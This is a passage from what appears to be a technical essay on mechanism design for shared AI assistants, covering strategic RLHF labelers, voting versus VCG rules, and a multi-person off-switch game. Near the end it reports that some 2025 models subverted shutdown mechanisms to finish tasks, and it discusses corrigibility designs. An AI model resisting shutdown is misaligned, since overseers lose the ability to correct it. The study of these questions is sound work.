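Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism in which people have a reason to reveal their second and later choices too. From here on, M is the number of options. The mechanism works as follows:

1. In each of M rounds, every person in turn chooses an option. The robot carries it out, and the person gets the reward, only if that person hasn't chosen it before.
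2. An option gets 1 point when somebody chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on.
3. After each round, the robot may stop and pick its final action completely at random. It does this with probability 1 − 1/2^(1/M), which gives an even chance that it stops at some point.
4. If it gets through all M rounds, it picks the final action by lottery, with each option's chance proportional to its points.

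People can't collect the same reward twice, and they would rather have a large reward now than later, so they choose rewards in order of preference. Their choices give the assistant a complete ranking.

The measure of success is *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible social welfare to the welfare a rule achieves. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the distortion of their mechanism is of order √(M log M), using a lottery from Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*. Its proof starts from the assumption that each person's values add up to 1. An option in place k can then be worth at most 1/k to that person, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much. An option's points are therefore never less than its total value to the group. If the best option has many points, the lottery picks it often enough. If it has few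 points, it can't be worth very much, and a completely random pick does well enough by comparison. Boutilier and colleagues put the distortion at no more than

2√(M(ln M + 1))

For 100 options, this is about 47, while a completely random choice has a distortion of at most M, or 100. But with fewer than 15 options, the guarantee is weaker than that of a random choice, and a team rarely considers as many as 15 plans.

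In the example with Ana and Ben, the lottery does slightly worse than choosing at random without asking anybody. Continuing and shutting down get 4/3 points each, and scaling back gets 1. Overall, the assistant scales back with a probability of about 30%, and the expected welfare is 0.661, compared with 0.667 for a random choice. The ranking shows that scaling back is everyone's second choice, but it doesn't show whether they consider it a good one.

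The bound also doesn't depend on the costly actions. In the same lottery with ordinary ballots, moving an option up the ranking raises its chance of winning, so a person can only lose by placing a worse option above a better one. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, point out that this lottery is strategyproof. They also prove that no strategyproof rule based on rankings has a distortion of a lower order. Gibbard's theorem allows the lottery because it amounts to drawing one person at random and then picking from that person's ranking.

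Having people act out their rankings may help them see why they should be honest, because they are rewarded at once for choosing their favourite. But with three people and three plans, the robot might have to carry out nine trial actions, and some plans can't be tried out. For example, once an assistant has finished moving the files for Ana, it can't leave them where they were for Chloe.

Making a rule strategyproof adds little distortion under these assumptions. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found a rule with a distortion of order √M for people who rank honestly, and no rule based on rankings can do better. Most of the loss therefore comes from using rankings instead of values. The distortion also depends on the assumption that each person's values add up to 1. If instead each person's best option counts as 1 and the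 rest can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the lowest distortion a strategyproof rule can achieve rises to order M^(2/3), as Ebadian and colleagues explain.

For a choice between two options, such as whether to shut down, Bhaskar and colleagues find the best possible strategyproof lottery. If two people out of three want the assistant to continue, it continues with a probability of 8/13, or about 62%. The two may hardly care while the third cares a great deal, so giving the third person's choice some chance reduces the worst-case ratio from 2 under a majority vote to about 1.44. However, this leaves a 38% chance that the assistant does what most of the team opposes.

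### The more the assistant does, the weaker the protection

A collegial mechanism works best when people still do much of the work themselves. When the assistant does a job nine times for every time a person does it, β is 1/9. In the voting example, lying can then benefit people with 27% of possible preferences, compared with 33% when demonstrations have no direct consequences. To keep β at 1, people would have to do the job as often as the assistant does, which gives up half the labour it could have saved. The July paper notes another drawback of keeping people in control. While operating the robot, each person pursues their own preferences rather than the group's welfare.

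A small β can affect even enjoyable actions, such as watching online videos. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a user who avoids clicking on a video to get better recommendations later. In an online experiment, it found that users adapt their behaviour to shape what they will see in future. A viewer who skips a video misses a few minutes of entertainment, but a click may affect their recommendations for weeks.

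The model also assumes that people value an action equally whether they or the robot perform it. This is often false for the work people most want to delegate. If Ben hates cleaning the kitchen, he will spend his own time on the desks, with no intent to mislead, and the robot will learn to leave the kitchen dirty. A larger β makes this worse, because it gives Ben more reason to do what he enjoys instead of showing the robot what he needs.

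People had no reason to fake records of work they did before they knew an assistant would learn from it, so these records avoid the incentive problem. But they go out of date and contain few examples of decisions that arise only once the assistant exists, such as whether to shut it down.

### What a shutdown request costs the person who makes it

Asking the assistant to stop takes Chloe one message and a few seconds, whether the file move would leave her worse off by 9, worse off by 5 or better off. All her possible requests therefore have the same direct value, so no choice of β can make her prefer the honest one. In this respect, a shutdown request is closer to a ballot than to an afternoon of cleaning. Chloe does lose the assistant's help if it stops, but that loss comes from the assistant's decision, so her calculation already includes it.

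A designer could require work from anyone who wants the assistant to stop. Suppose it stops only if someone files an emergency report, and the work of filing one is as bad for Chloe as losing 7. She files it if she would lose 9 by letting the assistant continue, but not if she would lose 5. She may have to call something an emergency when it isn't one, but that doesn't necessarily make the rule a bad one. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) shows that when people lose something by lying, the best rule can be one under which they lie.

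In Kephart's example, a buyer wants to accept fresh or decent produce and reject rotten produce. A sale is worth 20 to the seller, who can dye the produce to make it look better. Making decent produce look fresh costs 10, as does making rotten produce look decent, but making rotten produce look fresh costs 30. If the buyer accepts anything that looks at least decent, the seller will disguise rotten produce. If the buyer accepts only what looks fresh, the seller will dye decent produce but not rotten produce, so the buyer makes the right decision every time, which no rule that keeps the seller honest can achieve.

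The emergency report has much the same faults as a payment. The right amount of work depends on what Ana and Ben would lose, which they could exaggerate. If the work is useful to nobody, it is wasted, and the group ends up at −7 when Chloe would lose 9, as it did when the VCG money left the group. Like a charge of 7, the work can also keep Chloe from warning the others about corrupted files if she would lose only 5.

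## Training a shared language model on strategic feedback

Collegial mechanisms rely on actions that people lose something by faking, but companies usually train language models on clicks from *labelers*, who read two answers and choose the better one. A click has almost no direct consequences, so a labeler who wants to steer the model loses little by choosing the worse answer.

In RLHF, the developer collects many such comparisons and fits a reward model to them. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model introduced earlier, in which a labeler prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, penalizing it for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure treats all the labelers as one slightly inconsistent person, so it fits a single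 reward to their comparisons even when they disagree because they want different things.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which rule it follows. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and each answer can have any reward. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero shows that the best-fitting rewards satisfy, for every answer y,

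average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the rate at which y beats a randomly chosen rival. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

The mathematics goes back to Zermelo, long before language models. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* and warned that labelers can gain by misreporting, as voters can under any Borda count.

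Suppose five colleagues train an assistant to summarise meetings. Three like short summaries best, then medium, then long. The other two like medium best, then long, then short. Two of the three who like short summaries best falsely click the long summary whenever they compare it with the medium one.

| Summary | Average win rate, all honest | Average win rate, two people lie |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 60% |
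| Medium | 70% | 50% |
| Long | 20% | 40% |

The medium summary has the highest reward if everyone is honest, but the lie moves the short one to the top. This is the same tactic, burying, that made a false shutdown ranking advantageous. Here, though, the liars never mislabel a comparison that includes their favourite, the short summary, so a check of how people label short summaries would find nothing wrong.

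The result also depends on which answers the developer shows people. The medium summary leads because it beats the long one every time. If long summaries made up less than a fifth of the candidates, the short summary would have the highest reward even if nobody lied.

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. The short summary then wins when everyone votes honestly, beating each rival by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules of this kind as less manipulable than Borda. They may well be, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to them.

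Neither rule takes into account how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, some of a model's users are low-income students who care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, which help pay for college in the United States. The learned reward gives these students too little weight, because an answer can at most win every comparison, however badly someone needs it.

### A small lie and a ruinous one

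*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn a separate reward for each labeler and then combine these rewards. Each of k people labels n pairs of answers. A person's value for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, and the weights are private, as in Landolt and colleagues' model. A strategic labeler picks false weights and labels every pair as someone with those weights would.

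The paper's first example has two labelers and two features. We can call the labelers Ana and Ben, and take the features to be brevity and the use of sources. Ana cares only about brevity, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben cares only about sources, so his are (0, 1). The model can give a balanced answer with features (1/2, 1/2) or a terse one with features (3/4, 0).

| Ana's reported weights | Total for balanced answer | Total for terse answer | Model gives | Ana's true value | Ben's true value |
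|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 3/4 | Balanced | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 | Terse | 3/4 | 0 |

Ana doesn't care about sources, but she gains by pretending to dislike them. The lie would be hard to spot because, under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the terse answer over the balanced one 56% of the time when she is honest and 68% of the time when she uses the false weights.

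A labeler can still gain by misreporting when the model aims to help the worst-off labeler. If Ben's weights are (1/2, 1/2), the balanced answer is worth 1/2 to both him and Ana, while the terse one is worth 3/4 to Ana and 3/8 to Ben. The model therefore gives the balanced answer when both report truthfully. If Ana instead reports (1, −1), the balanced answer appears to be worth 0 to her, and the model switches to the terse one, which she prefers.

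Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one liar can destroy nearly all the value of the model. With numbers chosen to fit their construction, suppose ten people each value answer A at almost 1, while Ana gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Answer B is full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If Ana labels answers as though she gave emoji a weight of 10, the reported total is 9.9995 for B and 9.9990 for A. The model then gives B, so Ana gains 0.01 and the other ten lose almost 10 in total.

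Ana can claim such a large weight because the method measures strength of feeling by consistency. She only has to click the emoji every time to appear ten times as passionate as her colleagues.

A designer could limit this by scaling everyone's weights to the same length. That would stop the emoji lie, because Ana's weights, at length 1, could no longer outweigh ten other people's, but it wouldn't stop the smaller lie in the table. If Ana reports (0.6, −0.8), which has the same length as her honest weights, the terse answer scores higher than the balanced one, 0.45 to 0.4.

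### The price of ruling out lies

According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare in the worst case. That is a third for three labelers and 2% for fifty. More data doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from Gibbard's theorems about voting.

Suppose each person has a long list of answers worth almost 1 to them. Nearly all of these are worth nothing to anyone else, but one answer is on everybody's list. The shared answer has a total value of almost k, and every other answer totals about 1. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method either follows the labels of one person, who may be chosen at random, or chooses between two answers fixed in advance. One person's labels don't show which of their good answers the others also like, and two answers fixed in advance will almost never include the shared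 one.

The preprint uses a simpler case, in which the shared answer is everyone's second choice. This case doesn't fully establish the limit for methods that use chance. Such a method could draw one person at random and toss a coin between that person's top two answers. Nobody could gain by lying, and the method would find the shared answer half the time. If the shared answer is instead hidden in a long list, the limit holds for these methods too.

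The worst case arises only when there are many more possible answers than people. When there are few answers, the lottery over rankings from the previous section can guarantee more than 1/k, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers. However, people's tastes rarely differ as much as they do in the worst case, and a strategyproof method could do much better on ordinary disagreements.

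### The pessimistic median

To escape the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is named after the maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs) it starts from. It works as follows:

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make that person's own labels most likely.
2. Surround each estimate with a *confidence set*, a region that contains the weights behind the labels with high probability. It shrinks as the person labels more pairs.
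3. Choose one point from each person's set and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by its value under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the behaviour with the best score.

Taking the median limits exaggeration, as in the office lights example. The pessimism in step 4 steers the model away from behaviour that looks good only because the labels contain little information about it.

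With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i can gain no more from lying than a constant times

κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κᵢ measures how poorly the pairs given to that person cover the model's possible behaviours. It must account for every possible behaviour because a lie could push the model towards any of them. Labelers can't influence κᵢ because the developer chooses the pairs. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the possible gain from lying.

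The constant is large, though. It grows exponentially with the strength of people's preferences, because we learn little about how much someone prefers an answer if they almost always pick it. When values can differ by 10, as in the emoji example, the proof's constant includes a factor of about 22,000. The actual gain from lying may be much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee would require an impractically large number of labels.

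If everyone is honest, the average welfare lost per person is at most a constant times

√(d · log(k/δ) / k) + k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how poorly the labels cover the best behaviour. The same bound applies if people exaggerate in ways that are never worse for them than honesty, because such exaggeration keeps the direction of every preference intact.

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average. It shrinks as more people take part, which doesn't help a team of three. The second term grows with the number of people. If that number doubles, each person must provide about four times as many labels to keep the term constant, which is about eight times as many in total.

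The first term also has a flaw. The proof assumes that the median of many people's weights settles at their average, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but false if they are skewed. Suppose a third of a large company values a feature at 4, a third at 3 and a third at −9, as Ana, Ben and Chloe value the file move when Chloe's value is −9. The median is 3 and the average is about −0.67, whatever the company's size, so the algorithm would keep adding a feature that does more harm than good.

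### Features that don't compete

The algorithm's near-honesty depends on what Kleine Buening and colleagues call a *hyperrectangle* assumption, which is that the model can set each feature to any level in its range, regardless of the others. The best behaviour is then to set each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With an odd number of people and exact estimates, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Majority votes between two options are strategyproof, and because values add up across features, nobody has a reason to trade one vote for another.

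The assumption removes the conflict that made Ana lie. If brevity and sources were independent, the model could give an answer with features (3/4, 1/2), which she and Ben would both like at least as much as any other.

Without the assumption, people can manipulate the median too. Suppose only the balanced and terse answers exist, and Ana and Ben are joined by Chloe, who puts a weight of 2 on brevity and 0.6 on sources. The median weights are 1 on brevity and 0.6 on sources, so the balanced answer wins by 0.8 to 0.75. If Ana claims a weight of 2 on brevity, the median for brevity rises to 2, and the terse answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3.

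A language model can set some features almost independently, such as British spelling and bullet points, but people probably disagree more about features that trade off against each other, such as brevity and detail, or caution and willingness to help. The method also needs a list of features that captures everything people care about. It therefore seems better suited to a menu of style settings than to a model's general behaviour.

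The preprint contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how much people would gain by lying to a real model trained this way, or how much using the median would reduce quality.

### When ordinary training already rewards honesty

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict all this. The proof assumes that labelers always pick the answer they like better, without random slips, that the comparisons in training match the choices the model will face in use, and that people's values are weighted sums of known features.

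The explanation is that the trained model chooses between two answers at a time, at random, with the probabilities it has learned. Because training matches averages, each person does exactly as well overall as if the model drew a random labeler for every choice and followed the label that labeler gave. A false label therefore only makes the worse answer more likely in the choice it concerns. The two people who mislabelled long summaries would get more long summaries in place of medium ones, with no overall gain to make up for it.

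People can benefit from lying in their feedback when the developer pushes the model towards the single answer with the highest reward. Under the usual training objective, a reward gap of g between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e^(cg), where c is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 if c is 1 and by 148 if c is 50. Keeping the model's answers random helps keep feedback honest, but the model then often gives people an answer that most of them like less.

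Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how far total welfare falls below its maximum under RLHF and under a random dictatorship, which they show how to build into a single model. They used real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible welfare, although its loss has no limit in the worst case. That case requires a small group that cares intensely about something most people mildly oppose, and the researchers didn't find that pattern in their data.

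Under all three methods, some people did worse than if the model had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by setting a minimum for everyone's welfare and giving more weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. But that gives people a reason to appear badly off. The study assumed that everyone chose honestly, so it estimates how much worse off a strategyproof rule would make an honest population, not how many people would lie.

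### Giving accurate people more influence

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people misreport to platforms that collect their judgments. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites studies in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. It also cites the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, and attributes this bias to a wish for more influence. It gives no figures for either example. Wanting money or influence is a different motive from wanting a model to behave in a particular way.

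Hao and Duan design their method for people with the first kind of motive. It extends their earlier *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024). In each round, workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct, for example whether a road is congested. The platform trains its model on a weighted average of the reports. Later it learns the truth, perhaps from sensors in the road, and multiplies each worker's weight by

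1 − α · (average squared error)

where α is a small positive number.

The squared error makes honesty optimal. If a worker believes the probability is p and reports x, the expected squared error is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x = p. Other scoring rules can fail badly. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a worker gets a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and nothing for a larger one. Someone who believes 0.6 then expects a weight of 0.3 by being honest and 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

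Hao and Duan prove that over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T · ln(N) / 2). The average excess per round therefore shrinks to zero, but slowly. With 50 workers and weekly updates, the bound guarantees only that the average excess after 100 weeks is at most 0.42. By comparison, a worker who always says 50% has a squared error of 0.25 per round. In their experiments, the method learned faster than the bound guarantees, and the chance of following the most accurate worker rose from 1/N to over 0.9.

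The proof that workers report honestly assumes they want a large weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real workers may care about what the final model does. A worker could answer accurately for months to build up weight, then use it to misreport on the one question that matters to them.

A bigger problem for a shared assistant is that feedback can't be scored for accuracy when people want different things. No sensor can measure whether a short summary is better than a medium one. If the platform treated the majority's view as the truth, the two people who prefer medium summaries would be marked wrong every time. With α at 0.2, ten rounds would reduce their weight to 11% of everyone else's, even though they had been honest. They could keep their influence only by hiding their preference. Hao and Duan find the same fault in a common method that estimates the truth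 from the workers' own reports, because workers can gain weight by siding with the majority.

It still makes sense to weight people's factual claims by their past accuracy. If Chloe has often warned of damaged files and been right, the assistant should take her next warning more seriously. But her record is no reason to give her dislike of the new system more weight than Ana's approval of it.

### Paying for honest effort

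Labelers may also be lazy, and someone who clicks at random to finish quickly can damage the training data without wanting to steer the model. The VCG payments for fine-tuning described earlier charge people for influence but don't reward careful reading.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to *peer prediction*, a family of payments for honest opinions when nobody can observe a true answer. The simplest version pays people when their labels agree with a colleague's. But everybody can collect the money without reading anything by always clicking on the first answer, and people with minority tastes lose money by being honest. Among the five colleagues, someone who prefers medium summaries to short ones has one colleague who agrees and three who disagree. An honest label matches a randomly chosen colleague's 25% of the time, and a false one 75% of the time. More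 elaborate versions, such as the Bayesian truth serum of 2004, pay for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so a minority view can still earn money.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model a labeler who chooses how hard to work and whether to be truthful. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have, including one aimed at equilibria in which people label without informing themselves. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but in the abstract they say only that they hope to prove it has all three properties.

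Even a scheme with such a proof would be designed for people who label for the money. If a labeler can earn at most £5 more by being honest, but a slanted model would be worth £50 to them, the payment won't keep them honest.

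## What honest reporting costs in deference to shutdown requests

Votes and charges can both give people a reason to report honestly whether they want the assistant to stop. But a vote doesn't record how strongly they feel, and charges take money from the group, so either one reduces what the group gains when the assistant obeys a request. If that gain falls to zero, an assistant that only maximises the group's payoff has no reason to leave its off switch alone.

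We can measure this loss by extending the off-switch game to three people. Suppose the assistant is considering an action, and each person knows only its value to them. Let S be the sum of the three values. Acting at once gives the group E[S] on average, and switching off gives 0. If the assistant defers, the three people report and a fixed rule decides. The group then gets E[S·c] on average, where c is 1 if the rule lets the assistant continue and 0 if it doesn't. The value of deferring is therefore E[S·c] − max(E[S], 0).

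No published off-switch model seems to have several principals who report strategically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed a second human as an extension for future work. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) come closest in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, but their model has several AIs and one human, and they also leave multiple principals to future work. In Fickinger and colleagues' model, the principals act strategically, but they give demonstrations and have no off switch. The three-person calculations below are therefore illustrations, not published results.

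### Why only the direction of a wish can count

If the rule is strategyproof and no money changes hands, then for any fixed reports from Ana and Ben, all of Chloe's negative reports must have the same effect, and so must all her positive ones. For example, if the assistant stopped when she reported −9 but continued when she reported −5, she would report −9 whenever she stood to lose 5. The same holds if the rule uses chance, because she would choose whichever negative report made a shutdown most likely.

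Such a rule can use only whether each person wants to continue, not how strongly, so it is a vote. In *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making*, Drexl and Kleiner (2014) state the same result for committees that make a single yes-or-no decision. When a committee decides repeatedly, rules can take some account of how strongly members feel, but Drexl and Kleiner find that simple voting is often still best for a committee of two, however patient its members are.

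### When the action is as likely to hurt as to help

Suppose each person's value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Acting at once and switching off are both worth 0 on average. If the assistant knew each person's value, it would continue exactly when S was positive. S has variance 3, so this policy is worth an average of √(3/(2π)), or 0.691.

In a majority vote, the assistant learns only who supports the action and who opposes it. A supporter gains 0.798 on average if the action is taken, and an objector loses the same amount. All three people support the action with probability 1/8, and the group then gains 3 × 0.798 on average. Exactly two support it with probability 3/8, and the group then gains 0.798 on average, because the objector's loss offsets one supporter's gain. The group's expected gain is therefore 0.598.

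If Ana alone decides, she gains 0.399 on average, while Ben's and Chloe's values average 0. If any one objection stops the assistant, it continues only when all three support it, and their combined gain averages 1/8 × 3 × 0.798, or 0.299.

VCG payments lead to the right decision every time, so they recover the full 0.691. But each person pays 0.104 on average, because they are charged whenever their report reverses what the other two would have chosen. If the money leaves the group, which it generally must to keep refunds from giving people a new reason to lie, the team loses 0.311 and keeps 0.380, less than it would get by letting Ana decide everything.

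| Rule | Average value to the group |
|---|---|
| Honest strengths, no charges | 0.691 |
| Majority vote | 0.598 |
| VCG between two people, with the charges going to the third | 0.564 |
| One dictator | 0.399 |
| VCG, and the money leaves the group | 0.380 |
| Any single objection stops the assistant | 0.299 |

Voting can also beat VCG with other group sizes and distributions. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner study strategyproof yes-or-no rules that treat everybody alike, don't use chance, never need outside money and give nobody a reason to stay away. They prove that such rules can't return any of the charges to the group. If the distribution has increasing hazard rates, which roughly means that it has no long tail of people who care enormously, the best rule is a vote with no charges. In their example with two people, whose values are spread evenly between −3 and 3, ideal decisions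 are worth 1, the best vote 0.75 and VCG 0.5.

VCG becomes the best of these rules if the distribution of values has a long enough tail. It also beats any vote in a large enough group if some hidden fact changes how strongly people feel but not how many object, as when a fault makes the usual objectors' losses far larger. If the designer allows chance, the charges can go to a randomly chosen person, the sink, whose own report doesn't count. With four people and values between −3 and 3, this version yields about 1.22, compared with 1.13 for the best vote. With three people and normally distributed values, it does slightly worse than a majority vote, as the table shows.

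### When the action will probably help

An assistant usually proposes things it already expects to be useful. Suppose each person's value has mean 1 rather than 0, and still has variance 1. Acting at once is then worth an average of 3 to the group. The total value S is negative only 4.2% of the time. An assistant that knew how strongly everyone felt would stop in exactly those cases, which would raise the average to 3.029. Deferring to people who honestly report how strongly they feel is therefore worth 0.029 more than acting at once.

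When people report only whether they are for or against continuing, most of the value of deferring disappears. Supporters now gain 1.288 on average, while objectors lose only 0.525. If two people object and one doesn't, the group can still expect to gain 1.288 − 2 × 0.525, or about 0.24, so the assistant does better to continue. The best voting rule therefore stops it only when all three object, which happens 0.4% of the time. This rule keeps about a fifth of the value of deferring.

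Drexl and Kleiner give a general formula for this threshold. The assistant should continue if the number of supporters is at least

n · L / (G + L), rounded up,

where G is a supporter's average gain and L is an objector's average loss. With a mean of 0, this is 1.5, so two supporters are needed. With a mean of 1 it is 0.87, so one is enough.

The next table compares the rules when the mean is 1. An action is "harmful" if S is negative.

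| Rule | How often it stops the assistant | Share of harmful actions it stops | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strengths, no charges | 4.2% | 100% | 3.029 |
| Stop only if all three object | 0.4% | 10% | 3.006 |
| Ignore everyone | 0% | 0% | 3.000 |
| Majority vote | 6.8% | 73% | 2.991 |
| VCG, and the money leaves the group | 4.2% | 100% | 2.937 |
| One dictator | 15.9% | 61% | 2.766 |
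| Any single objection stops the assistant | 40.4% | 100% | 2.301 |

Obeying a majority is worth 2.991, slightly less than the 3 from ignoring everyone. The votes still carry useful information, as a comparison from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. They contrast a person pressing the switch with a lightning strike, which turns the assistant off for reasons unrelated to the payoff. Lightning that struck 6.8% of the time would reduce the group's payoff by 0.203 on average, while a majority's requests reduce it by only 0.009. But any loss removes the assistant's reason to defer, and in this example deferring produces a loss once each person's average gain rises above about 0.89. If people reported strengths honestly, deferring would never make the group worse off, however high the average gain.

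Payments do even worse here. The VCG charges average 0.092, about three times the 0.029 gained from better decisions. Giving the charges to one person whose report doesn't count helps more. If the assistant assumes this person gains the average of 1, the result is 3.009, a little better than the best vote.

Requiring work for a shutdown, as with the emergency report, doesn't help here. Kwiek points out in *Efficient Voting with Penalties* that punishments can reveal how strongly voters feel, but that nobody recovers the welfare the punishments destroy. Suppose any one person can stop the assistant by doing some tedious work. However much work the designer requires, people who do it gain a net average of at most 0.53. The other two lose an average of 2 between them, so the team would do better without this option.

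### Why an assistant would ignore true alarms

The vote that is best for the group on average stops only one harmful action in ten. About 63% of harmful actions have exactly two objectors. When exactly two people object, they are right about the group's interest 41% of the time, but the assistant overrules them because it can't tell those cases from the other 59%, in which stopping would leave the group worse off overall.

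Nobody in this calculation lies, since the vote gives them no reason to. The discount on a warning can be even larger if people can invent one. In the file move, the assistant should stop after Chloe's warning if the chance of corrupted files is above 2/17, or about 12%. Suppose 1% of such moves corrupt files and Chloe always notices and speaks up. In a share d of the safe moves, she merely dislikes the new system but claims to have seen corruption. When she gives a warning, the probability that it is true is

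0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99d).

This is above 2/17 only if d is below 7.6%. If Chloe dislikes one safe move in five, the assistant should ignore all her warnings. The group then loses 15 on one move in a hundred, and 5 of that loss is hers. Being honest when a move is dangerous doesn't fix this, because the assistant can't tell a true warning from a false one unless she has evidence it can check.

### When a manipulable rule is good enough

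A designer could also ask people how strongly they feel, add up the answers and accept that some will exaggerate. If the scale has limits and everyone picks one extreme or the other, the result is the same as a majority vote. With a mean of 0, this rule is worth 0.598 when everyone exaggerates and 0.691 when everyone is honest, so a team whose members always all exaggerate or always all answer honestly does at least as well with it as with a majority vote.

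With a mean of 1, the same rule is worth 2.991 or 3.029. It beats the best vote if the whole team is honest in at least 40% of its decisions, and beats ignoring everyone if that share is at least 23%.

The problem arises in teams where only some people report honestly. If Ana and Ben answer honestly and Chloe always reports the largest positive or negative number the scale allows, she decides alone. The group then gets only 0.399 with a mean of 0 and 2.766 with a mean of 1. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment on averaging, only 5.7% of votes were honest, so assuming that a team is honest 40% of the time seems optimistic. Colleagues who know one another might be more honest than paid strangers, but a designer who isn't sure of that should probably use the vote.

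### Obeying requests whatever the sum

So far, a shutdown has counted as useful only if it increased the group's total payoff. The opposing view is that an assistant should stop when people ask it to, even if it calculates that stopping will leave them worse off. The calculation could be wrong, and if the assistant overrules people whenever the calculation favours continuing, they can't correct the mistake. Benavoli and colleagues cite evidence that models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

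Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* formalizes this view. The assistant has five separate objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. On the first objective, it scores +1 for waiting for the human's reply and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. The calculations above would then have no effect on whether the assistant obeys.

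*Corrigibility Transformation* instead describes a method for adding acceptance of shutdown to any goal. The result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depends on the assistant already trying to maximise a person's payoff, which nobody knows how to guarantee. A designer could also strengthen the incentive to defer by making the assistant less certain of what people want than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the assistant can provide, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

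Nayebi proves that obeying people and benefiting them are logically independent, so an assistant can accept every shutdown request and still do harm on average. The design guarantees an average benefit of at least 0 if the human stops every action that looks worse than switching off, given what the human knows, and if switching off is not itself harmful on average.

With three people, the assistant still needs a rule for combining their requests. If one request is enough to shut it down, the group never ends up below 0, because whenever S is negative at least one person loses and will make that request. A majority vote doesn't give this protection, since two people with small gains can outvote one with a large loss.

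But a guarantee of at least 0 is weak when ignoring everyone gives an average value of 3. With a mean of 1, the single-request rule stops 40% of actions, about nine in ten of which would have helped the group, and the average value falls to 2.301. False requests lower it further. If 5% of the people who would gain from an action ask for a shutdown anyway, for instance to carry out a threat, then an action that would benefit all three principals continues only if none of them makes a false request. This reduces the average value to 2.301 × 0.95³, or about 1.97.

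This loss may still be acceptable. Suppose one action in a thousand hides a disaster outside the normal distribution, and only one person notices it. Obeying single requests is then better than ignoring everyone if the disaster would do the group more than about 700 in harm, which is roughly the value of 230 ordinary actions. A designer can make the loss much smaller by having a request pause the assistant for an inspection. If a pause loses 0.1 and the inspection always finds the disaster, the rule loses about 0.04 per action and is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than about 40 in harm. An assistant that can delete a company's records could plausibly do that much harm, but one that books meeting rooms probably couldn't.

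Under Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem, the right response can also depend on the circumstances. Thorstad drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because encouraging a shutdown may be good when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

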